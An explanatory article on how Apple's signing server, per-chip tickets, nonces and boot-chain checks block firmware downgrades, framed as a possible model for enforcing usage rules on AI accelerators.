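# Apple's per-device firmware signing and its use as a model for AI chips

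## Why a valid signature does not stop old firmware from coming back

Apple runs an online service that approves or refuses each installation of system software on iPhones, iPads and, in their default security setting, Macs with Apple chips. During an installation, the service receives a description of the software and a number that identifies the device's processor. If Apple still permits that version, the service returns a signed approval that works only on that processor. If Apple has withdrawn the version, the installation fails even though it is genuine Apple software. Apple's *Glossary* calls the process "system software authorization", but outsiders mostly use the service's internal name, TSS (Tatsu Signing Server). The service governs firmware, which here means both the low-level software that starts and runs a chip and the signed parts of the operating system.

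A firmware update could make existing AI accelerators (the data-center chips that train and run AI models) enforce rules about their own use, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes. But an owner who could reinstall the earlier firmware could remove those rules. Apple's per-device signing interests people who want such rules because requiring approval for each chip is one way to prevent this.

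### Hashes, signatures and the boot chain

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes from it a short number of fixed length, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Change one bit and the result is completely different, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct another file that matches a given hash. iPhones of the early 2010s used a function with the name SHA-1, whose hashes are 160 bits long, according to saurik, in *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?*. (saurik is the online name of Jay Freeman, who wrote Cydia, an installer for iPhone software outside Apple's App Store.)

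Digital signatures build on hashes. The maker of a device holds two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a firmware file, the maker computes the file's hash and transforms it with the private key; the result is the signature. A device with the public key can undo the transformation and compare the outcome with a hash that it computes from the file itself. Written out, the device checks that

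Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = true

and only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes.

The device needs a copy of the public key that attackers cannot replace. Apple puts it in the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs. This code is fixed in the silicon during manufacturing, and not even Apple can change it afterwards. When an iPhone starts, the boot ROM loads the bootloader, iBoot, and checks its signature before running it. iBoot then does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Apple (2026) calls this a chain of trust. Phones with an A9 or earlier processor also run a Low-Level Bootloader (LLB) between the boot ROM and iBoot. The cellular modem and the Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security processor, each run a similar check on their own firmware.

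Every later stage of the boot chain depends on the boot ROM being correct. Apple can fix a flaw in iBoot or the kernel with an update, but a flaw in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip. Draschbacher (2024) describes new chips as the only fix in *iOS Platform Security*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology.

If a check fails, the phone stops starting up and enters recovery mode, or the more basic DFU (Device Firmware Upgrade) mode if the boot ROM finds nothing it can start. The owner must then connect the phone to a computer by cable and restore it, which installs a full copy of the system and returns the phone to its factory settings. People also use a restore to install a particular version on a working phone.

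### The gap

Suppose a maker signs and publishes version 1 of a phone's firmware. Researchers then find a flaw in it that lets anyone holding the phone take full control of it. The maker fixes the flaw and signs version 2, and the owner installs it.

An attacker now connects the phone to a computer and restores version 1. The phone computes the hash of the version 1 file and checks it against the version 1 signature. They still match because the file, the signature and the public key in the boot ROM haven't changed since release. The check doesn't take into account the date or whether version 2 exists. So the phone starts version 1, and the attacker exploits a flaw that the maker fixed long ago. Installing an older version over a newer one is called a downgrade, and doing it to bring back a known flaw is a downgrade attack.

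A valid signature proves that the maker approved the file at some time and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the maker would approve it now. Apple still issues open-ended signatures like this for Macs whose owners choose a lower security setting. It calls them global signatures and writes that one "can be used on any Mac, for any amount of time", provided the Mac is in that setting.

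Apple's *iOS Security* (2012) describes an attacker who gets hold of someone else's device, installs an older version of iOS and exploits a vulnerability that the newer version had fixed. Malicious software can do the same without physical access to the phone. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker who has broken into a running Android kernel but would lose control at the next restart. The attacker installs an older, more vulnerable version of Android, restarts into it, and uses its flaws to gain control that survives restarts. The attacker can then also switch off updates.

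On Apple's devices, though, many of the people trying to reinstall old firmware have been the owners. Jailbreaking a device removes the vendor's limits on what software it will run. In *Caching Apple's Signature Server* (2009), saurik put the share of iPhone users who did this at upwards of 10 percent, though that figure may be generous because it comes from a jailbreaker. According to saurik, these users wanted applications that Apple had kept out of its store, functions that it reserved for newer models, and above all extensions that changed how existing software behaved. A jailbreak of this kind needs a flaw to exploit, so once Apple has fixed the flaw, an owner who has updated wants the old version back. The owner may not need to keep the old version for long, since saurik observes that a user could take control of the device on that version and then perhaps work back up to a newer one.

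The maker cannot cancel an old signature by changing it, because copies of the signed file are already in circulation. It can instead send devices a revocation list of signed files that they must no longer accept. PCs have such a list as part of UEFI Secure Boot, their counterpart to Apple's boot chain. The list helps only if somebody keeps it current. Microsoft fixed one flaw in the Windows boot process in January 2022. More than a year later, WeLiveSecurity's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) reported malware that still exploited the flaw on fully updated Windows 11 machines. The malware came with its own copies of the old files, which had valid signatures and were still missing from the revocation list.

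Server processors have had the problem too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that AMD's Milan generation has no rollback protection for one of its bootloaders, so an attacker can reinstall a flawed version.

### A counter in the chip, or a server that must approve

Designers have two main ways to close the gap, and both add a condition to the signature check.

One is a rollback counter, a number inside the chip below which the device refuses older firmware. Call the stored number *c*. The maker gives each firmware version a number *v* and includes it in the signed data, so that nobody can edit it without breaking the signature. The device then accepts firmware only if the signature is valid and

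*v* ≥ *c*

and over time it raises *c* as newer firmware comes into use. In the example, version 1 carries the number 1 and version 2 the number 2. Once the phone has moved to version 2 and raised its counter to 2, version 1 fails the test, since 1 is less than 2, and its perfectly good signature no longer helps. Google uses this rule in Android Verified Boot, with a separate number for each of several parts of the system, all of which must pass. The number need not rise with every release. Google raises it as people discover and fix security flaws, so two versions with the same number can still replace each other in either direction.

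The rule works only if an attacker cannot turn the counter back. Chips often keep the counter in fuses, which they can burn but never restore. Android calls for storage that shows signs of tampering. *RFC 9124*, a document on firmware updates from the IETF, the internet standards body, requires sequence numbers that only increase and forbids them from returning to zero after reaching their maximum.

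The other remedy, which Apple chose for its phones, is to require a live server to approve each installation. The device no longer accepts the general signature that the maker publishes with the files on its own. It also requires a response that the server has signed for that particular installation. The server keeps a list of versions it will still approve. When version 2 comes out, the maker can take version 1 off the list, after which nobody can get a new approval for it. A version's signing window is the period during which the server approves it. Comparing version numbers lets people deliberately keep a device on an old version, and saurik attributes Apple's choice partly to a wish to prevent this.

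Apple's approval is a signed piece of data, which people can copy. If it identified only the software, one approval for version 1, obtained while Apple was still signing that version, would work on every phone forever. Apple therefore includes two more numbers in each approval.

The chip ID, or ECID (Exclusive Chip Identification), is a 64-bit number unique to each processor. In a step called personalization, the server includes this number in what it signs, and the device rejects an approval that carries another processor's number. Apple notes that the chip ID is not a secret. It doesn't need to be, because an attacker who knows it still can't sign an approval without Apple's private key.

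If an approval were tied only to the chip ID, an owner could save it and use it again on the same phone years later. Reusing an old approval this way is called a replay. A nonce, which is a random number used only once, prevents this. The device generates a nonce for the installation and sends it with the request, the server signs it along with the rest, and the device accepts the approval only if it contains that nonce. Suppose a phone generates 7291 today (real nonces are far longer). An approval containing 7291 works for today's restore, but next year the phone will generate a different number and the saved approval will not match. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, every request includes both the chip ID and a nonce, and this exchange is why updating any device with an Apple-designed chip always requires a network connection.

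### iPhone signing up to 2009

None of this was in place on the first iPhones, whose boot chain had gaps even before the question of old versions arose. The iPhone Wiki's *Pwnage* sets out which stage checked which:

| Device and firmware | Boot ROM checks LLB | LLB checks iBoot | iBoot checks kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First iPhone and iPod touch, before version 2.0 | No | No | Yes |
| First iPhone, first iPod touch and iPhone 3G, from version 2.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
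| Second-generation iPod touch and later devices | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Before version 2.0, the phone checked the bootloaders' signatures once, when it wrote them to its flash memory, and then discarded the signatures. Apple assumed that anything in that memory must have passed the check. But only the kernel protected that memory, so anyone who could alter the running kernel could write modified bootloaders, and the phone would start them from then on. Version 2.0 kept the signatures, and according to The Apple Wiki, the LLB also began to check iBoot. But the boot ROM in phones already sold still loaded the LLB without checking it, and Apple could not change that ROM. The iPhone Dev Team, a group of jailbreakers, built a tool that exploited this weakness, and saurik wrote in 2009 that the trust chain on these devices was "completely defeated" until new hardware came. Banning old versions would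 have achieved little on these phones, because their owners could already run modified firmware of any version.

The new hardware began with the second-generation iPod touch, whose boot ROM refused an LLB with a bad signature. *An analysis of iBoot's Image4 parser* (amarioguy, 2025) traces the boot ROM design of later iPhones to the same device. That design is a reduced version of iBoot that validates the chain from power-on. With every link now checked, the remaining gap was the one in the example above. Apple signed iPhone OS 2 (iOS was then called iPhone OS), but according to saurik, that version had no protection against downgrades.

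Apple introduced per-device approval with the iPhone 3GS in June 2009. On June 26, iClarified's *GeoHot Says iPhone 3GS Owners Should Do This Now* (2009) reported a warning from the jailbreaker GeoHot that the phone had a new ECID field, and that iTunes, Apple's desktop program for managing iPhones, now contacted Apple during a restore to obtain signatures "just for your device". Owners saw the message "Verifying restore with Apple...". The system at first used the chip ID but no nonce, which Apple added only with iOS 5. saurik immediately saw that Apple could use the server to block its own earlier releases as well as modified firmware, by declining to sign those releases again. By mid-September, iPhone OS 3.1 was out and Apple was refusing to sign 3.0, according to iClarified's *Saurik Creates Signature Server for iPhone 3GS Jailbreakers* (2009).

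## What the device sends and what Apple's server signs

Apple distributes each version of iOS as an IPSW file, a ZIP archive that anyone can download. Besides the firmware, the archive contains a build manifest, which lists the firmware files with a hash for each. One archive can serve several models, and for each model the manifest has separate lists for erasing the phone and for updating it in place. In a restore by cable, a program on the computer (iTunes, the Finder on newer Macs, or an open-source substitute) picks the list that fits the connected phone.

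The program then reads the chip ID and a hash of a fresh nonce from the phone, because the archive cannot contain them. The program adds both to the list of file hashes and sends everything to Apple's signing server. If the phone updates itself wirelessly, software on the phone does this work instead.

### The request

The request is a text file of named values. The table lists the main ones and the four-character codes that mark the same values in current tickets.

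| Name in the request | Code in the ticket | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApChipID | CHIP | Type of chip, the same for every chip of that design | Build manifest |
| ApBoardID | BORD | Type of circuit board | Build manifest |
| ApECID | ECID | Chip ID, unique to one processor | Phone |
| ApNonce | BNCH | Hash of the phone's current nonce | Phone |
| One entry per firmware component, with a "Digest" | DGST | Hash of that component | Build manifest |

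Apple's field name ApChipID is misleading because the field holds only the chip type. The field names come from The iPhone Wiki's *SHSH Protocol*. Volunteers no longer update that wiki, but the names match a later sample request in *Spitting Image*, a book appendix about Apple's software images.

Apple's *cryptexctl-personalize*, a manual page for a tool that requests signatures, gives a real example of an identity: chip type 0x8015, board 0x6 and chip ID 0x184d610044a83a (0x marks numbers in base 16). Another phone of the same model would share the first two numbers but have a different chip ID. Newer phones also send a second nonce, which belongs to the Secure Enclave. Other fields distinguish phones Apple sells from its internal development units.

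The component entries cover the bootloaders, the kernel, the Secure Enclave's firmware and the small temporary system that carries out the restore. They also cover images such as the low-battery symbol and the Apple logo. Jailbreakers in the iOS 4 years had replaced the logo with a pineapple.

The server never receives the firmware. An IPSW firmware file is often larger than 3 gigabytes, while the server rejects any request above 65,536 bytes, according to The iPhone Wiki. Apple describes the same arrangement for its Security Research Device, a special iPhone on which approved researchers can run their own code. Apple receives the device's identifiers and hashes of the code, but not the code itself. The server therefore can't examine the code. It can only compare the hashes with ones it already has or apply a rule about the device.

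The request also doesn't prove that it comes from the phone it names. According to its manual page, Apple's tool lets a user enter the identity of a phone that isn't connected, and it fills in zeros if the user leaves out the nonce hash. Jay Freeman's service relied on this openness to collect approvals for jailbreakers. It eventually had tens of millions of chip IDs on file, and for a time it requested approvals for all of them whenever Apple released a new version. According to The iPhone Wiki, Apple's server also accepted nonces of the wrong length and perhaps requests with no nonce, at least in the server version its contributors tested.

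So the server cannot check whether a nonce is fresh; only the phone can, because it stores the nonce it generated. Apple's *cryptex-image4* (2020), a manual page on its signing format, concludes that an attacker needs the device as well as its identity numbers to obtain a ticket that will work on it.

### The server's decision

Apple describes the server's work in a few steps:

1. The server compares the hashes in the request with those of the versions whose installation Apple currently permits.
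2. If it finds a match, it adds the chip ID to the hashes.
3. It signs the result and returns the signed data.

If Apple no longer permits the version, the server returns an error code with the message "This device isn't eligible for the requested build." The iPhone Wiki reports the same message for requests that ask for a forbidden property, such as treating a customer's phone as a development unit. A successful answer contains the word SUCCESS and the ticket. The code on docs.rs for *idevice*, an open-source library for communicating with iPhones, still parses answers in this form and still sends the request over an unencrypted connection. Someone intercepting the connection could read the chip ID, which Apple doesn't treat as secret, but could not alter the ticket without invalidating its signature.

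Whether Apple's server signs a request can depend on the individual chip as well as the firmware version. The server has a list of the chip IDs of all Security Research Devices. Apple writes that the server can grant requests from these phones that it would decline from an ordinary iPhone.

Apple's server evidently checked that it could approve each file listed in a request, but not that the list included every file a phone needs to start up. For iOS 6.0 to 6.1.2, Freeman's software mistakenly left some firmware files out of the list it sent. The server signed the shortened lists anyway, and the tickets passed the signature check that Freeman's service ran on them. But no phone could start up with those tickets, because they lacked hashes for the missing files. Freeman had to tell users that all the iOS 6 tickets the software had requested were useless.

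### The ticket, with an example

Write *M* for the message that the server signs:

*M* = (chip type, board, chip ID, hash of nonce, list of component hashes)

The ticket is then

ticket = *M* + Sign(private key, *M*)

where the plus sign means that the server attaches the signature to the message. It also attaches certificates, which help the phone check the signature. The ticket that *Spitting Image* decodes is about 5,500 bytes long, and *M* takes up a little over half of it.

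Take two phones of the same model, A and B, and invent some short values. Phone A has chip type 80, board 6 and chip ID 1234. It generates the nonce 7291, whose hash is d4. The version to install has just two components, a bootloader with hash 3c and a kernel with hash 9f. The server finds both hashes among the permitted versions and forms

*M* = (80, 6, 1234, d4, [3c, 9f])

Suppose the signature of this message is 5e77. The ticket is *M* followed by 5e77, and phone A accepts it. Someone then copies the ticket and the firmware to phone B, which has chip ID 5678 and has generated a nonce with the hash 1b.

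| Field | Ticket for phone A | Phone B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | 80 | 80 | Match |
| Board | 6 | 6 | Match |
| Chip ID | 1234 | 5678 | **Fails** |
| Hash of nonce | d4 | 1b | **Fails** |
| Bootloader hash | 3c | 3c | Match |
| Kernel hash | 9f | 9f | Match |

The signature is also valid on phone B, since Apple signed the message and it hasn't changed. Phone B rejects the ticket because the chip ID in it belongs to another processor. The nonce hash doesn't match either, but even if both phones had generated 7291, phone B would reject the ticket because of the chip ID alone. Replacing 1234 with 5678 in the ticket would not help, because 5e77 is not the signature of the changed message.

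### One signature per file, from 2009

Apple developed this ticket in stages. When it introduced per-device approval with the iPhone 3GS, each firmware file already had its own signature at the end, and Apple kept that layout. For each file, the server returned a small block of data containing the chip ID and a new signature, which jailbreakers call an SHSH blob. The restore program replaced the file's general signature with the blob and sent the modified file to the phone.

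The new signature had to cover both the file and the chip ID, so the server needed a hash of the two together. Computing it in the ordinary way would have meant sending the file to Apple or storing every file on the server, possibly hundreds of megabytes. Apple avoided this with a property of SHA-1, which cuts its input into blocks of 64 bytes and works through them in order, keeping a running value of 160 bits. If *b*ᵢ is the block at position *i*, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, then

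*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ)

where *f* is SHA-1's mixing step. After the last block of the file, the running value *h*ₙ depends on every byte of the file. Anyone who has *h*ₙ and the length so far can carry on hashing without having the file.

Apple computed *h*ₙ in advance for each file and published it in the build manifest as a "partial digest". The restore program sent it along, and the server finished the calculation:

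*H* = *f*(*h*ₙ, chip ID and padding)

Apple's server then signed *H*. The phone later hashed the whole modified file from the beginning, including the chip ID, and got the same *H*. One partial digest in the sample request on The iPhone Wiki is 28 bytes long and stands for a bootloader of about 152,000 bytes.

The boot ROM of the iPhone 3GS checked these signatures itself. Two older models, the iPhone 3G and the second-generation iPod touch, had no such check in their boot ROMs. According to iH8sn0w (2012), in *Downgrading iOS*, a talk at a jailbreaking conference, Apple brought both models fully into the signing system with iOS 4 in 2010 by adding the check to their bootloaders.

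This format required a lot of computation from Apple's server. iH8sn0w counted about 17 files in each version that needed their own signatures, so if ten million phones installed an update, the server had to compute roughly 170 million signatures.

### One ticket for all files, from 2011

With iOS 5, Apple moved the approval out of the firmware files and into a single signed block that the server returned, called the APTicket (AP stands for application processor, the phone's main chip). The APTicket contained the hashes of the firmware files, the chip ID and, for the first time on the main processor, a nonce. iH8sn0w noted that Apple's modem approvals already worked in a similar way.

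The nonce was meant to stop people from reusing saved approvals, and the other changes saved work. Because the chip ID was in the ticket, the restore program no longer had to insert it into every file. The ticket could then list ordinary hashes of the files as Apple had published them, so the server no longer had to complete a partial digest for each file. saurik estimated that the change cut the number of signatures by a factor of 10 to 20.

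That estimate fits iH8sn0w's count if one ticket replaces all 17 signatures, but at first it did not replace all of them. The boot ROMs of existing phones could check only the older kind of signature, and Apple could not change those ROMs. The two bootloaders that a boot ROM could load first, one for a normal start and one for a restore, therefore each still needed a blob. Once running, either bootloader required a ticket instead of blobs for everything loaded after it. The server computed three signatures for these phones, two blobs and a ticket, instead of 17, so the saving was closer to a factor of six.

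The leftover blobs also weakened the new protection. They contained no nonce, so someone with saved blobs could still get an old first bootloader past the boot ROM. If that bootloader came from iOS 4, it did not require a ticket.

### The Image4 manifest, from 2013

Removing the last blobs required a new boot ROM, and that came with the A7, the chip in the iPhone 5S of 2013. It reads a format called Image4, which Apple still uses. An Image4 file can have three parts:

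- The payload is the firmware component, such as the kernel.
- The manifest is the ticket.
- The restore information contains the nonce itself, while the manifest has only its hash. The phone needs this part when it starts from its own storage.

Only the manifest has a signature. Older firmware files came from Apple with a general signature already attached, but the payloads in an IPSW file now have none. amarioguy stresses that the bootloader never trusts a payload without a manifest. No iPhone will therefore run downloaded firmware files until the server has signed a manifest listing their hashes.

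One group of entries in the manifest describes the device, using the codes CHIP, BORD, ECID and BNCH from the table above. Each component also has its own group. For example, the kernel's group has the code krnl and contains the kernel's hash under DGST. Apple's published source file *img4.h* defines a manifest as "a set of constraints that describe a host environment", meaning the conditions a device must meet before it may run the listed components. A manifest is "personalized" if those conditions include one device's chip ID.

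Signing all the components together also makes startup faster. Once one stage has verified the manifest, the next can match its hash and skip the signature check. amarioguy gives this as one reason for the single manifest and traces the design back to the APTicket. Apple also replaced its own binary format with ASN.1, an international standard for describing data, so common tools can now display a ticket. The iPhone Wiki's *IMG4 File Format* lists Apple's reason for that choice as unknown.

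The first Image4 chips still used SHA-1. Later ones use SHA-384, whose hashes are 384 bits long, and RSA signatures with 4,096-bit keys.

One restore can need several tickets, because other chips in the device have their own firmware. The modem's ticket is the oldest example. According to its change log, libimobiledevice, a project that writes open-source software for Apple devices, added more kinds of signing request as new hardware appeared, including several for Macs in 2021 and one for an iPad Air in 2022. The project later moved the code for these requests into a separate library, libtatsu, as nikias announced in *NEW* (2024).

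### From the ticket to the key in the chip

Apple uses a chain of keys, rather than the single private key described so far. The public key in the boot ROM belongs to the Apple Root certificate authority, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*. The server signs tickets with a different key, and each ticket comes with certificates that connect the two. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder and may be used for particular purposes.

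The iPhone Wiki's *APTicket* describes two certificates in each ticket. The phone works through them like this:

1. With the root key, it verifies the first certificate, which belongs to Apple's secure boot system, and takes a public key from it.
2. With that key, it verifies the second certificate, called the leaf certificate, and takes another public key from it.
3. With the leaf certificate's key, it verifies the signature on *M*.

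The servers that answer requests need only the private keys for the leaf certificates, and Apple can replace those keys without changing anything in the phones. The root's private key never has to be on an online server.

Apple limits the damage a stolen leaf key could do. It usually issues separate leaf certificates for different families of chips, and each certificate contains rules for the manifests its key may sign. According to Apple's *LocalPolicy signing-key creation and management*, a rule can require a field to be present, to be absent, or to have a particular value. Most of the leaf certificates that amarioguy knows of require one exact value for the chip type. A thief with the key for one type of chip could sign manifests for phones with that chip, but phones with other chips would reject them.

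The rules also guard against errors by Apple. A leaf certificate for personalized tickets contains the rule "ECID must exist", so if a server fault produced a ticket without a chip ID, phones would refuse it even though the signature was correct. The certificate for the global signatures on Macs with a lower security setting has the opposite rule, "ECID must not exist".

All the signature checks depend on the root certificate. amarioguy points out that a researcher who could replace it in a copy of the bootloader could run a private signing server, and the other checks would still work normally. On a phone as sold, the boot ROM prevents this, and it also prevents Apple from changing the signature method for the first stage on existing chips. In Apple's 2025 system releases, amarioguy found the first code for checking Image4 signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Some of this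 code verifies an RSA signature and then one made with a newer method, ML-DSA-87. amarioguy had not seen the new kind of certificate that this code uses in the boot chain of any device on sale.

### What Apple has published about the server

Apple has documented the format of a ticket better than the server that issues it. Its security guide, manual pages for researchers and source code such as img4.h all describe the format, but the guide has only one sentence on how the server decides whether to issue a ticket. None of these sources explains how Apple protects the signing keys, who in the company can change the list of permitted versions, or what records the server keeps. Apple's manual page calls the server the Trusted Signing Service, while outsiders expand the initials TSS as Tatsu Signing Server.

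Most other details come from people who watched the traffic or sent the server test requests. The iPhone Wiki's *Tatsu Signing Server* records that in late 2012 Apple briefly left a list of the server's functions open to the public. The wiki also describes a second server, SpiderCab, which Apple's staff can reach only through the company's private network. It reportedly signs test versions of iOS and old versions that the public server no longer signs. Outsiders can't confirm this, but the ticket format would allow it. Apple still has the keys, so it could approve any old version again by putting it back on the list of versions the server will sign.

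## How the device checks the ticket at installation and at every start

When Apple's server signs a ticket, it cannot verify that the named phone sent the request or that the nonce is fresh. The phone runs these checks each time it loads a piece of firmware, both during a restore and whenever it starts up.

Apple's security guide outlines the process. amarioguy published a much more detailed account in October 2025, after disassembling the iPhone 16 Pro Max's bootloader and a copy of a boot ROM. The account should hold for most current Apple devices, because Apple builds the same decoding library into the boot ROM, iBoot, the kernel and the Secure Enclave's own boot ROM. These programs differ mainly in how they compare a ticket's contents with the device.

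### The check, step by step

Suppose that iBoot is about to load the kernel. It goes through these steps:

1. It clears the memory it is going to use and reads the device's identity from fuses in the chip and fixed connections on the circuit board. It now has the chip ID, the chip type, the board type and some settings.
2. It copies the kernel file from storage into memory and works only on the copy. Otherwise an attacker could swap the file after the check and before its use.
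3. It looks for a manifest, which is the ticket in its current form. If there is none, iBoot rejects the file.
4. It verifies the certificates that come with the manifest, up to Apple's root certificate, and then the signature on the manifest itself.
5. It looks for the kernel's entry in the manifest. A missing entry is fatal, as Freeman's users found with their iOS 6 tickets.
6. It applies the rules in the leaf certificate, such as the rule that a chip ID must be present.
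7. It computes the hash of the kernel.
8. It compares the manifest's description of the device with the identity from step 1. Where the situation calls for it, it also compares the nonce hash.
9. It compares the kernel's entry in the manifest with the kernel, including the hash from step 7.

If any step fails, iBoot wipes the file from memory, records the reason and stops loading. The boot ROM does the same on phones that Apple sells, but on chips with development fuses it can let an untrusted file run.

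The identity in step 1 comes from the hardware, and neither the file nor a connected computer can influence it. A ticket requested with a false chip ID therefore fails in step 8.

The rule for a match depends on the kind of value. Hashes must agree in every byte. Some numbers, like the chip ID, must be equal, while for others one must only be at least as large as the other. amarioguy lists the "security epoch" among the numbers that iBoot checks. Apple raises this number from time to time to separate newer firmware from older, less safe firmware. It looks like the rollback counter described earlier, which would mean that Apple uses both a counter and a live signer.

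A kernel that passes all nine steps must normally also use the same manifest as the previous stage. Without this rule, someone with two genuine tickets for one phone could start a current bootloader and then an old kernel. A special field in a ticket can lift the rule, but according to amarioguy, only Apple's employees can get tickets with that field.

The signature check is separate from the comparisons. Researchers who run modified copies of iBoot, for example in virtual machines, usually disable only the comparisons in steps 8 and 9. amarioguy notes that these copies still reject any manifest without a valid signature.

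### Why later stages can skip the signature check

All the files in the boot chain rely on one manifest, so Apple's code verifies the manifest's signature once and afterwards recognizes the manifest by its hash.

The boot ROM runs first, so it has no earlier result to rely on and carries out the full check. It then stores the manifest's hash, *h*₀, in a hardware register and locks the register. When iBoot loads the next file, it computes the hash *h* of the manifest that came with that file. If

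*h* = *h*₀

the two manifests are identical. The boot ROM has already verified the signature, so iBoot skips steps 4 and 6. It still has to hash the kernel and compare the result with the kernel's entry. The shortcut establishes only that the manifest is genuine, and someone could have attached a genuine manifest to an altered kernel.

All this depends on the stored hash being correct. amarioguy considers an attacker who can write to any part of memory while iBoot is running, but cannot yet run code there. If the hash were in ordinary memory, that attacker could replace it with the hash of a forged manifest, and iBoot would skip the signature check on the forgery. The attacker cannot change the locked register, and iBoot halts if it finds the register unlocked.

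Sealed Key Protection also uses the register. This feature ties the encryption keys for a user's data to the system software that the device has started, so the keys may be unavailable if someone gets the device to start different software.

### A fresh nonce for a restore, a stored nonce for a start

The nonce check works differently in a restore and at an ordinary start, and this difference determines what Apple's server can control.

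In a restore by cable, the computer sends the phone the first firmware file. The phone's hardware generates a random nonce and keeps it in registers so it stays the same while the computer fetches a ticket from Apple. When the ticket arrives, the phone hashes the nonce in the registers and compares this hash with the one in the ticket.

At an ordinary start, the phone loads the first file from its own storage. Apple keeps the original nonce beside the ticket, in the Image4 file's restore information. At each start, the boot ROM reads this stored nonce, hashes it and compares the result with the ticket. If the phone generated a new nonce instead, the ticket from its last restore would no longer match, and the phone would need a new ticket from Apple every time it started.

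Phone A from the earlier example generated the nonce 7291, whose hash is d4, and Apple signed a ticket containing d4. Suppose the owner tries to reinstall the same version a year later with the saved ticket, and the phone now generates the nonce 8846, whose hash is e0.

| Event | Nonce that the phone uses | Hash of that nonce | Hash in the ticket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First restore | 7291, newly generated | d4 | d4 | Match |
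| Start on the next day | 7291, from storage | d4 | d4 | Match |
| Start five years later | 7291, from storage | d4 | d4 | Match |
| Restore after one year with the saved ticket | 8846, newly generated | e0 | d4 | **Fails** |

A matching nonce at an ordinary start does not show that the ticket is recent, because an older ticket stored with its own nonce would also match. The phone therefore has to block old versions during the restore, which is when later attacks on the nonce took place.

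None of the nine steps uses a date or a connection to Apple, so a ticket never expires. Apple confirms the principle for Macs in their default setting, which it says behave like iPhones and start only software that was "the latest that was available at install time".

Suppose a phone installs version 1 in January and Apple stops signing that version in March. The phone will still start version 1 in April, or ten years later without a network. Its owner loses version 1 only by replacing it, either deliberately or because a fault forces a restore. The server controls changes of version, but not how long a phone can keep using its current one.

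This arrangement suits a phone, which people expect to work without a signal or during a server failure. But it means Apple cannot use tickets to retire a dangerous version from phones that already run it. Apple couldn't easily change this by adding an expiry date to new tickets. amarioguy found that the parser ignores fields it doesn't recognize, so existing boot ROMs would ignore the date. AI accelerators meant to stop working after a set time would need to be built with code that checks the time limit, as in the expiring licenses discussed later.

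### The system volume and the other processors

The kernel is only a small part of iOS. The rest takes up gigabytes, and hashing all of it before every start would cause a long delay. Since iOS 15, Apple has avoided this delay by storing the system files on a signed system volume, which has a tree of hashes.

The bottom level of the tree contains hashes of the data in the files. Each level above contains hashes of the level below, up to a single hash at the top that Apple calls the seal. Changing one byte in any system file would change its hash and each hash above it, up to the seal. The ticket contains the value that the seal should have. iBoot compares the two before it starts the kernel, and the kernel then checks each piece of data against the tree when it reads it. This means a ticket of a few thousand bytes can cover every byte of the system. Owners of iPhones and iPads cannot turn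 these checks off.

Apple's other processors check their own firmware instead of relying on the main processor to do it. iBoot sets aside memory for the Secure Enclave and passes along its firmware without checking it. The Secure Enclave's own boot ROM copies the firmware into protected memory and checks its hash and signature there. If the check fails, the Secure Enclave stays unusable until the chip resets. Since the A10 chip, the Secure Enclave's boot ROM has also locked a hash of the firmware into a register. The chip uses that hash to form certain encryption keys, so those keys depend on which firmware is running.

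The Secure Enclave's firmware has an entry in the phone's main ticket, but the Secure Enclave generates a separate nonce for it. Someone who controls the main processor's nonce therefore cannot automatically install old Secure Enclave firmware. The baseband, or cellular modem, has its own ticket as well as its own nonce, and it verifies its firmware with its own keys. A restore to an old version of iOS can fail because of the Secure Enclave or the baseband, even if the main processor would accept the old files.

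In iOS 16, Apple added another separately signed part, the cryptex, which is a sealed disk image containing some of the system's files. Apple can replace a cryptex without reinstalling the rest of the system, and it uses cryptexes to deliver small fixes between full updates, now called Background Security Improvements. Cryptexes have their own manifest, Cryptex1, which lists hashes for the disk images and their seals.

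Apple documents how the Mac checks the Cryptex1 manifest. Each installed copy of macOS has a LocalPolicy, a settings file signed by the Mac's Secure Enclave. The LocalPolicy contains one hash for the main manifest and another for the Cryptex1 manifest, so the Mac can update one without the other. During startup, the kernel checks the Cryptex1 manifest against the second hash. The LocalPolicy also contains a number that increases whenever the Mac installs new cryptexes. When the Mac applies a new cryptex, it uses this number instead of the usual nonce to prevent replay.

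### Full and Reduced Security on the Mac

The LocalPolicy also records a choice that iPhone owners do not have. For each copy of macOS on a Mac with an Apple chip, the owner can choose one of three security levels:

| Level | Signature that the Mac requires for iBoot | Protection against old versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full Security (the default) | Personalized, for this Mac only | Yes, through Apple's server |
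| Reduced Security | Global, valid on every Mac at this level | None from the signature check |
| Permissive Security | Global, but the owner can sign a custom kernel on the Mac itself | None from the signature check |

Apple's case for Full Security is based on the security epoch. A Mac that relies on global signatures can compare new software only with the newest epoch it has encountered. If it last updated in epoch 1, it will accept software from epoch 2, even though Apple may have reached epoch 5. Apple's server always has the current epoch and can refuse to sign anything older. Personalization also prevents an approval for one Mac from working on another.

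Reduced Security gives up both protections. The Mac accepts the global signature that comes with the software, so it can install an old version of macOS even if Apple's server no longer permits it. The owner can also add third-party kernel extensions, which are pieces of code with the same powers as the kernel. The Mac still rejects system software that Apple never signed. Permissive Security relaxes that rule too and lets people run a kernel they built themselves, but some decryption keys then become unavailable.

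Apple tries to ensure that only the owner can lower the security level. To do so, someone must hold down the power button, which malicious software cannot do, to start the Mac's recovery system, and then authenticate as an authorized user. The recovery system always runs under Full Security. Apple enforces this with rules in the certificate that accompanies the recovery system's LocalPolicy.

An attacker might instead save a LocalPolicy from when the Mac was at a lower security level and put it back later. To prevent this, Apple includes the hash of another nonce in the LocalPolicy and keeps the nonce itself in the Secure Storage Component, a protected memory chip attached to the Secure Enclave. When the owner changes a security setting, the Mac replaces the nonce and signs its current policies again, so every older policy fails at the next start.

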